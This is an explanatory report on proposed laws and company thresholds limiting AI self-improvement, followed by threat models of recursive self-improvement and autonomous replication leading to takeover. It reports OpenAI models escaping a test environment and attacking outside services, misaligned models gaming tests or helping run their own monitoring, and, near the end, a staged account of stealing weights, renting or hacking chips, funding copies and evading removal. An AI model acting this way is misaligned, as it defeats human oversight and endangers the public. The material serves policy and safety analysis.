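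The bill would create the agency, which would concentrate on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license their training and deployment, and set standards for kill switches and for "air gaps", which keep a computer physically disconnected from outside networks. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier lab and report directly to the agency. The bill also addresses replication through controls to stop models escaping, but the reported ban does not mention copying.

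The criminal penalties would not cover self-improvement itself. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. A team that ran a self-improvement loop inside the company, with every log switched on and nothing released, would break the ban and perhaps the licensing rules, but apparently would not commit either crime. The loop is also most likely to start this way, since a developer can use a model for its own research before releasing it. The penalty for disabling logs would still help enforce the ban, because an inspector would need those logs to prove that one model had improved another.

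Khanna said he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities, rather than on requests from AI executives. He also wants the government to seek enforceable agreements with other countries and to use targeted export controls against China and other adversaries. That partly answers the objection that a country that bans a useful precursor alone gives its rivals an advantage, though the domestic ban would not depend on reaching those agreements.

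The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a second test besides general capability. As Sanders and Casar summarise it, a system counts as superintelligence if it could plan and execute the "disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the United States government. The test doesn't depend on how the system acquired that ability, so a model that had it would be illegal whether it had improved itself or people had built it without help from AI.

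Their ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause on all "advanced AI development" would last until a new federal regulator was operating and had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke or tried to evade either measure would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

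Khanna's ban would apply to a company whose agents had taken over all of its AI research but were still poor at law, medicine and most other work. The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill might not apply unless its clause on precursor characteristics covered the agents. The bill's pause would still stop the company, because it halts all advanced development. In the short run, the Sanders–Casar bill would therefore restrict the company more tightly than Khanna's, even though it hardly mentions self-improvement and Khanna's was written to ban it. The difference between the two bans would matter later, once a regulator began approving new models and had to decide how much of the work AI could do.

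Neither bill was near a vote. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office described the bill he was sponsoring with Casar as forthcoming (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), and the sponsors unveiled it on 23 September (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Khanna had shared only a summary of his bill by the end of that month. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will need to start again.

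Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that bills in both Britain and the United States sought to ban superintelligent AI. The British bill therefore targets a level of general ability, like the Sanders–Casar bill, and a function ban like Khanna's would need separate legislation.

### California's speed limits

California's most detailed bill would slow self-improvement down, an idea that first came from the governor's office. On 18 November Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would give the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes this as a model designing its successor "without human input". That definition is so narrow that if an engineer chose one setting for the successor, a company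 could argue that a human had contributed.

Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation. Wolffe (2026) reports in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom did not want to wait and planned an executive order to let state agencies implement new AI rules faster.

California state senator Josh Becker and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, put forward the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, the first day of the legislative session. Becker's office had announced it three days earlier in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a company could devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power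 for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A company would also have to let some time pass before a new model could help to train its other models. Every quarter, the state's Office of Emergency Services would reconsider the cap and the waiting period and reset them where needed.

Suppose the office capped the share of a company's chips that could be used for self-improvement at 10 per cent. A company with 200,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this work. If it bought another 400,000, it could use 60,000, triple the original number, and still comply. Better methods would also let it do more with the same chips. The cap would mainly stop a company from moving all its chips into self-improvement at once, and measuring the share would be hard.

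The waiting period would limit the speed of the loop. If each new model had to wait three months before helping to train another, a chain in which every model trained the next could complete at most four rounds a year, however capable the models became. This directly addresses the fear that improvement will outpace people's ability to respond. The waiting period would also be easier to check than the cap, provided inspectors could tell when a company had finished a model and when it first used it. But each round could still bring a large jump in capability, and the rule would not stop a company from making one very capable model in a single step.

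The bill would make the developers publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power went to safety and how much to advancing capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of the evaluations was still being worked out. Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring the bill. Bonta's office had sued OpenAI the month before over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he said he did not expect Congress to act soon.

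News outlets reported what looks like a second California proposal on the same day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. The Becker–Bonta bill, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* summed up as "speed limits", allows some self-improvement to continue, which a moratorium would not. The reported contents otherwise overlap little, so these are probably separate efforts, although "moratorium" could be a loose description of Becker's waiting period. If legislators passed both, the cap and the waiting period could take over when the moratorium ended.

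### Company thresholds

AI companies have their own rules on self-improvement, which mostly require safeguards, whereas the bills require a stop. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company names a dangerous ability in advance and tests its models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must protect the model's weights better or restrict its use, but may then continue, which a ban would not allow.

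Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it by either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, a pace sustained for several months.

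OpenAI's rule resembles a ban at the Critical level, because the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI decides which safeguards are adequate, and therefore when the halt ends. Its separate Critical threshold for cybersecurity shows how little a halt may delay a model. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach that threshold, and OpenAI was unveiling the model at the time.

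Anthropic made a firmer promise in 2023, when it said that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision that critics cited in a statement covered by The Next Web in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). A unilateral commitment applies whatever a company's competitors do, so it is the hardest kind to keep when they are close behind.

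Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its public share sale, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold. It based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. After the February change, it was no longer bound by a promise to pause.

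A threshold based on expectations applies earlier than one based on test results, which is an advantage when the danger is speed. Anthropic's statement also gave legislators a developer's own account, in a document with legal consequences, of how it saw its research speeding up, which no outside test could easily produce. The weakness is that the company sets the threshold, judges whether it has met it and can rewrite the consequences, as it did nine months earlier.

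Sanders makes this a main argument for legislation. His office quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise together with pledges by OpenAI and Meta to stop development when they could not make it safe, and says that none of the three took meaningful steps to keep its word. The companies' best defence is that a developer who stops alone gives the lead to a rival who may be less careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework reflects this concern by letting the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The same concern also supports a law that binds every developer at once.

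In September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, state legislators who wrote their states' AI safety laws, asked frontier developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework as a stopgap. Outside parties would verify that each company kept to the agreed pace until safety research caught up. The legislators said the agreement should not replace state, federal or international action. Companies could no longer use the excuse that none of them can risk slowing down alone, as long as all the serious competitors joined and none withdrew.

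### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They asked for the power to slow automated research later, warning that they "could be close to automating AI research" and that capabilities might then advance too quickly for people to understand or control.

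The letter's signatories wanted the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to pace AI development, but they did not ask any company to slow down at the time, Fortune (2026) reported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that staff from such bitter rivals had agreed on this position.

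There is a good case for building the verification tools first. A company or country that agrees to slow down needs some way to check that the others are doing so, and a ban that nobody can verify mostly restrains honest developers. But if automated research is as close as the signatories think, the tools may not be ready in time, and the letter leaves everyone free to continue in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute asked for immediate limits on self-improvement alongside investment in verification. Becker's bill is similar on a smaller scale, since it would impose limits first and use monthly reports to adjust them.

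The table compares the proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Trigger | Exceptions | When it lifts | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red line | An AI copying or improving itself, including by making a system of similar or greater ability | Capability | Explicit human approval and assistance | No end date | No fines or prison; loss of market access for countries that fail an audit | Non-binding statement by scientists |
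| Global Call's example | Developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves | Capability | Explicit human authorisation | No end date | Severe national penalties, to be set by governments | Campaign; no treaty |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Models that recursively self-improve, or change their own objectives or controls | Act or capability; unclear for self-improvement | Activity a federal agency has approved | When federal safeguards exist and the agency approves | Criminal, for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Planned |
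| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders–Casar) | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, or could disempower humanity | General capability | None in the summary | Never; a wider pause ends when a regulator and its rules are in place | Corporate death penalty; up to 20 years in prison | Unveiled |
| British bill | Superintelligent AI | General capability | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Reported in September |
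| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker–Bonta) | Exceeding a share of computing power for self-improvement; using new models too soon to train others | Act | Work within the limits | No end date; quarterly review | Unclear | Introduced in California |
| California moratorium | Self-improving AI | Unclear | Unclear | Temporary; length unclear | Unclear | Introduced in California |
| OpenAI's threshold (2025) | Further development at the Critical level | Capability or measured speed | High level needs only safeguards | When OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None | Company policy |
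| Anthropic's threshold | Nothing outright | Accelerated progress, observed or expected | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | Met in November |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | None | Open letter |

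## How AI that improves AI could lead to a takeover

Most of these proposals respond to the same feared sequence of events. AI systems become good enough at AI research to speed it up. The research produces better AI systems, which do the next round faster still, and capabilities grow too quickly for safety work and human oversight to keep up. Eventually one of these systems has goals that its developers never intended, and it is so far ahead of everyone else that nobody can stop it from taking control.

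Each step depends on the ones before it, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step, and a ban on AI improving AI needs to block only one of them. The evidence is weaker for the later steps. Companies can measure how much of their research AI does, and outsiders have measured how fast one company is progressing. Whether progress will keep accelerating depends on a number that researchers can estimate only roughly, and the steps after that are supported mostly by argument.

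### How much research AI already does

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and keeping training runs going. It also takes research, meaning choosing experiments and interpreting the results. The feared path to takeover depends on AI systems getting good at both.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code whatever their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported getting about four times as much done with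 the newest model as with no AI, and the company suspects that this is somewhat high too.

Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible without failing its checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The multiple depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs would go 52 times faster. But the exercise is the same kind of work as the data-loading fix that the engineer gave her coding agent, and the newest models are far better at it than people.

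Models are weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people did badly. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

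Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

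Favaro and Clark respond to the possible objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. They argue that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers make a model bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is good at. This is a persuasive argument that AI can speed up research a great deal, but a less persuasive one that research could run without people, who would still be needed to choose directions and notice dead ends.

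The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed similar evidence in response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation of AI research, with stronger evidence for engineering than for judgement. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028. In a simple forecast, METR projects that AI will do more than 99 per cent of the tasks in AI research by 2032.

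### How much faster progress has become

Extra research labour speeds up progress only if a shortage of labour was slowing it down. If coding is half of a project and AI does it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It has already affected Anthropic, where human reviewers became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

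The best evidence on the overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it let METR use its models for free.

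METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with clear goals and checkable answers, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

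METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

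Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The benchmarks have problems too, since models are approaching the top score on many of them, and nobody knows how closely progress on well-specified tasks tracks progress on messier work.

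When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores showed, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. IFP also reports that Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had seen no recent speed-up in its own benchmarking as of August 2026.

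Part of the disagreement comes from unequal access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see an unchanged trend with a single jump when Mythos appeared. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes that view much harder to defend. A regulator who relied on public models would therefore notice an acceleration late.

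Company statements are a poor guide to how much AI is speeding up AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that put the speed-up at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. In the first week of November, Anthropic was still saying only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that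 the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in that assessment.

### Faster research and a loop that feeds itself

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. If it made every researcher at a company ten times as productive and then stopped getting better at research, progress would jump to a higher speed and then slow down again as the easy ideas ran out. For progress to keep accelerating, each round of research has to improve the AI researchers by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

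Progress at twice the old speed is strong evidence that AI is speeding up research. Cotra explains why it is also evidence, though weaker, of a self-feeding loop. A model's capability depends on computing power and on software, the methods that turn computing power into capability. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better software takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter about equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, because the required increase is the square of the software speedup.

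Even that would only start the faster pace. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help them more and more just to keep the pace steady. Cotra therefore estimates, with wide uncertainty, that AI has by now made researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. On this argument, AI's contribution must already be growing, but it is unclear whether it will grow fast enough to make the pace rise further, as an intelligence explosion would require.

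A simple growth model shows what the answer depends on. Let S be the level of software, with computing power fixed. If S doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, or can run better ones that get the same amount of extra research done. The percentage rate at which S grows is then

growth rate of S = constant × S^(a − b)

The parameter a measures the return to research effort. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. It is lower if researchers get in one another's way. The parameter b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, each researcher's percentage progress halves every time S doubles.

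Doubling S therefore multiplies the speed of progress by 2^a, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^b, because their work is harder. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio r = a/b. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder work, and each doubling of S takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and growth slows. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time.

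If a is 1, then b is 0.83 at r = 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(0.83 − 1), or 0.89, times as long as the one before. At r = 0.8, b is 1.25, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month and gives the time for ten doublings, which improve software about a thousandfold.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
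|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 4½ years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | just over 2 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | just over 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | under 3 months |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that, in the model, an unlimited number of them fit into about nine months. That cannot happen, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. At some point r has to fall below 1, but nobody knows how far software could improve before then.

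The rows with r below 1 deserve as much attention as those with r above 1. At r = 0.7, software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) think this is roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading systems at the time, including hardware growth. But the systems improving at this rate would already be able to replace human AI researchers, so governments could face a very difficult year even if the feedback loop slows down.

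### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r for research done by AI systems, so researchers study past work by people and estimate how much more effort each doubling of efficiency took. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, and consider the one for image recognition the most relevant. Epoch compared the growth in the efficiency of training image-recognition systems with the growth in the number of people publishing in the field. Its central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

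Epoch's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how efficiently systems learn from trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problem. These estimates are weaker evidence about frontier AI, partly because the chess and logic programs Epoch studied mostly do not use neural networks.

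Eth and Davidson raise these estimates of r to account for two omitted sources of progress. Companies also improve models after their main training, for instance by connecting them to better tools, which could as much as double r. Some new methods give models abilities they never had, which could double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and researchers in a software-only explosion would not. Their final range includes both a loop that dies out and one that accelerates rapidly.

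The data are also worse than the precise figures suggest. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made their own estimates of r for Epoch, which also fell on both sides of 1. Counting papers about language models misses work that those models borrow from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that transformers use. If research grew more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them, a count based only on company effort underestimates r. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate, and they think the evidence for this is weak.

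The model itself has a deeper problem. Economists built it for whole economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but an intelligence explosion would multiply that number many times over within a few years. The model also sets no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel, so with enough of them it predicts almost instant progress. Real researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before they can design the next.

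### Whether computing power would stall the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a million brilliant ones sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. Ho and Whitfill show that if research requires ever more computing power for experiments, the loop stalls whatever the value of r, because research can only grow as fast as the number of chips.

They also try a milder assumption, under which extra researchers always help but help less when computing power stays fixed. They give computing power a weight of about two-thirds in research, based on its likely share of companies' research spending. With computing power fixed, r then falls to a third of its original value, and all of their estimates drop below 1. Their central estimate from OpenAI's spending and staffing between 2022 and 2025 falls from just under 1 to about 0.3.

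Eth and Davidson have several answers. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them every year. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A vast workforce of AI researchers could waste fewer experiments by catching bugs beforehand, choosing tests more carefully and stopping them once the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools for an existing model, need few chips to test.

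The reply about experiments needing less compute is only partly convincing, for a reason Eth and Davidson raise. As models improve, a useful experiment may need a bigger model, since a test on a system the size of GPT-3 might reveal little about one many generations later. Researchers may also have made much of their past progress from easy ideas that each new generation of chips made possible, and they would lose that source if the number of chips stayed fixed. The lower end of Eth and Davidson's range, 0.5, allows for some of this, but Ho and Whitfill's calculation goes lower.

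The largest models take months to train, which could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run took two months and each later run took nine-tenths as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. The delay would give people time to react, and the company would have to give up some growth in capability to keep shortening its runs.

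The 2026 figures from Anthropic do not settle the argument, because they come from a company with a growing supply of chips and cannot show what would happen with a fixed supply. Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much less the teams with smaller budgets discover, or testing whether methods that work on small models still work on large ones. Their question matters less for a company that can keep buying chips, because the loop can then keep accelerating with a lower return on research.

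### Why safety work and oversight might fall behind

The next step assumes that safety work will speed up less than capability work. This is uncertain because a company could assign its automated researchers to either, and the most impressive project Anthropic reports was on a safety problem. If a company assigned most of its automated researchers to safety, safety work might even speed up more than capability work.

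It would have to choose to, though, and IFP warns that competition pushes companies to invest in capability instead. Some safety work is also harder to automate. AI makes the fastest progress on tasks with a clear score, such as making a program run faster. It is much harder to score whether a model would behave well with real power and nobody watching, and a model could learn to look good on whatever test its developers chose.

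People also can't check work as fast as AI can produce it, so as AI writes more of the code and designs more of the experiments, a company's staff see a smaller share of what goes into the next model. IFP distinguishes this loss of oversight from the effect of speed alone. Faster progress brings dangers sooner, such as models that can help design a virus, and leaves less time to prepare defences, while weaker oversight can create new dangers at any speed. Frontier companies already struggle to control some of their models. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

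The worst case combines weak oversight with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic fears that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more common and less understood until people lose control. A model in charge of training its successor would help choose the successor's data and tests, so a small flaw could be passed on without any person making a decision that allowed it.

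A well-aligned model might instead find safety methods that people had missed, or be wise enough to stop the work if it found none. Much would then depend on the first system to take over the research, so people have a strong reason to be sure of that system before handing it the job. Anthropic concedes that people may not manage to build tools that would show which way things were going.

### How a lead could turn into a takeover

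A misaligned system could do only limited damage if defenders had equally capable systems, so the last step assumes that one system gets far ahead. Fast progress makes this easier. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If progress became ten times as fast for both, that lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old rate.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates AI progress from the point when AI can fully replace human AI researchers. It estimates about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress would take place within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. These estimates depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions, including a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate and an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times. The assumptions are informed guesses,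 which the simulation does not test.

Companies use new models internally before they release them, so the public might not see a company's lead growing. IFP worries that faster research would widen the gap between a company's own models and everyone else's, and expects the advantage could be greatest in hacking and persuading people. A misaligned system inside the company would already have access to the company's chips and code, and might be helping to run the monitoring meant to catch it.

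But a system far ahead in AI research would not automatically control anything else. Anthropic points out that even a fully automated research loop would be held back by slower processes outside it. For example, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election come sooner. Armies, factories and power stations also need people to keep them running. To take over, the system would have to get around these limits by seizing computer networks, persuading people to help or hiding until it controlled enough machinery. This is the weakest step in the sequence and has the least evidence for or against it. Even a failed takeover attempt could do enormous harm.

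### What a ban would interrupt

A ban on AI improving AI would stop better software from adding to the research effort. In the growth model, S could still rise, but research effort would grow only as fast as companies could hire people and buy chips for their experiments.

That would still allow a lot of progress. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for 2022 to 2025 imply that the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled every year, while OpenAI's staff more than doubled and its spending on computing power grew almost fourfold. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude could do software tasks that take people about four minutes, and a year later it could do tasks that take them about an hour and a half. For nearly all of that year, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code.

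METR's figures allow a rough estimate of what a ban would do today. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, a perfectly enforced ban would slow it to about 1.2 times its old speed. If a dangerous ability is four years away at the old speed, the company would reach it in a little over two years without the ban and in about three years and five months with it, a delay of about 15 months.

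A ban would gain much more time if AI's improvements to AI began to compound. At ten times the previous speed, four years of progress would take less than five months, so a ban would delay it by more than three years. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on r. If r is well below 1, a ban would impose a heavy burden for a delay of about a year. If r is above 1, a ban could make the difference between a gradual change and one too fast for anyone to control. Companies may not learn which is true until the acceleration has begun.

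Weaker rules act on different parts of the loop. California's proposed cap on the share of computing power used for self-improvement would reduce the number of AI systems doing research without changing r. A company at r = 1.2 would go through the same acceleration more slowly, and buying more chips would speed it up again. A waiting period before a new model may train others would work more like the training-time bottleneck, except that the company could not shorten it.

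Under a ban on self-improvement, adding chips would still make models more capable, and might do so faster. A company that could not use its chips to run AI researchers could use them for larger training runs designed by people. Slowing that growth would require a limit on computing power, such as the one in ControlAI's plan.

A broad ban would also slow some safety research. The agents that worked on supervising stronger models were AI systems improving how people train AI, so a rule like ControlAI's could forbid their project along with capability research. IFP prefers a narrower approach it calls pacing, in which governments would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move people and chips into safety research, or into helping the public use existing AI. This would let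 automated safety work continue, but nobody has set the thresholds yet, and a company could describe much of its capability research as safety work.

A ban would not eliminate misalignment either. A system that people designed without help from AI could still have the wrong goals, and the people in charge could still fail to notice. But they would have more time to look for problems and would know more about how the system was built.

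## How autonomous replication could lead to a takeover

A misaligned model could copy its weights to outside machines, and the copies could then rent or steal more machines. By the time anyone responded, there might be too many copies in too many places to remove. The copies could spend months gathering money and access and becoming more capable before trying to take control. A ban on AI improving AI might delay the development of a dangerous system, but it would not help anyone switch off one that had already escaped.

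### Five stages of replication

The model first has to obtain a copy of its weights. The makers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights on guarded servers, so an escaping model would have to steal them, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The model then needs computers with suitable chips, which it could rent or break into. Next it has to install itself by moving a very large set of files, starting the software that runs them and checking that the copy responds. It has to pay for the machines unless it has broken into them. Finally, it has to survive attempts by the machines' owners, its developer and the police to remove it.

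Survival is probably the hardest stage. A model needs to steal its weights only once, but its copies would have to stay hidden every day from people who learn from each copy they find. Test results from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also suggest that survival is harder. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to the third quarter of 2025, found that the best ones did well at simplified versions of getting computers and money but struggled to install copies and keep control of the machines.

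Stealing a closed model's weights could be just as hard if its developer guarded them well. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) want security strong enough to stop both AI systems and the most capable human attackers from taking them. They expect this to take years of work, far beyond what leading companies do now.

### What a copy costs to run

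Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, another name for its weights, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill about 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of memory, and the chips have to hold all of it while the model runs. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each would only just hold the weights. The model also needs room for the text it is working on, and operators often link chips in groups of eight, so sixteen is a realistic number. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, one copy costs

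16 chips × $2 × 24 hours × 30 days = $23,040 a month.

Smaller models are far cheaper. The figures below are based on hourly rental prices that Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) give in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* for two open-weight models they tested.

| Model size | Chips for one copy | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 | $1–2 | about $700–1,400 |
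| 122 billion parameters | 2 | $5–8 | about $3,600–5,800 |
| 1 trillion parameters (the example above) | 16 | $32 | about $23,000 |

A copy of the largest model would have to earn $32 an hour, day and night, to cover the rent on its chips. One copy can work on many tasks at once, so a model that was good at paid work or fraud could plausibly earn that much. A hundred copies would cost $2.3 million a month, which would be hard to earn and spend without a bank or chip provider noticing.

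A small model is cheap to run and easy to hide, but worse at earning money and evading experts. A large model might be better at both, but it needs servers that few organisations own, and those organisations would probably notice someone else using sixteen of their chips. This trade-off is weakening as small models improve. Air and colleagues expect the 27-billion-parameter model to fit on a top consumer graphics card.

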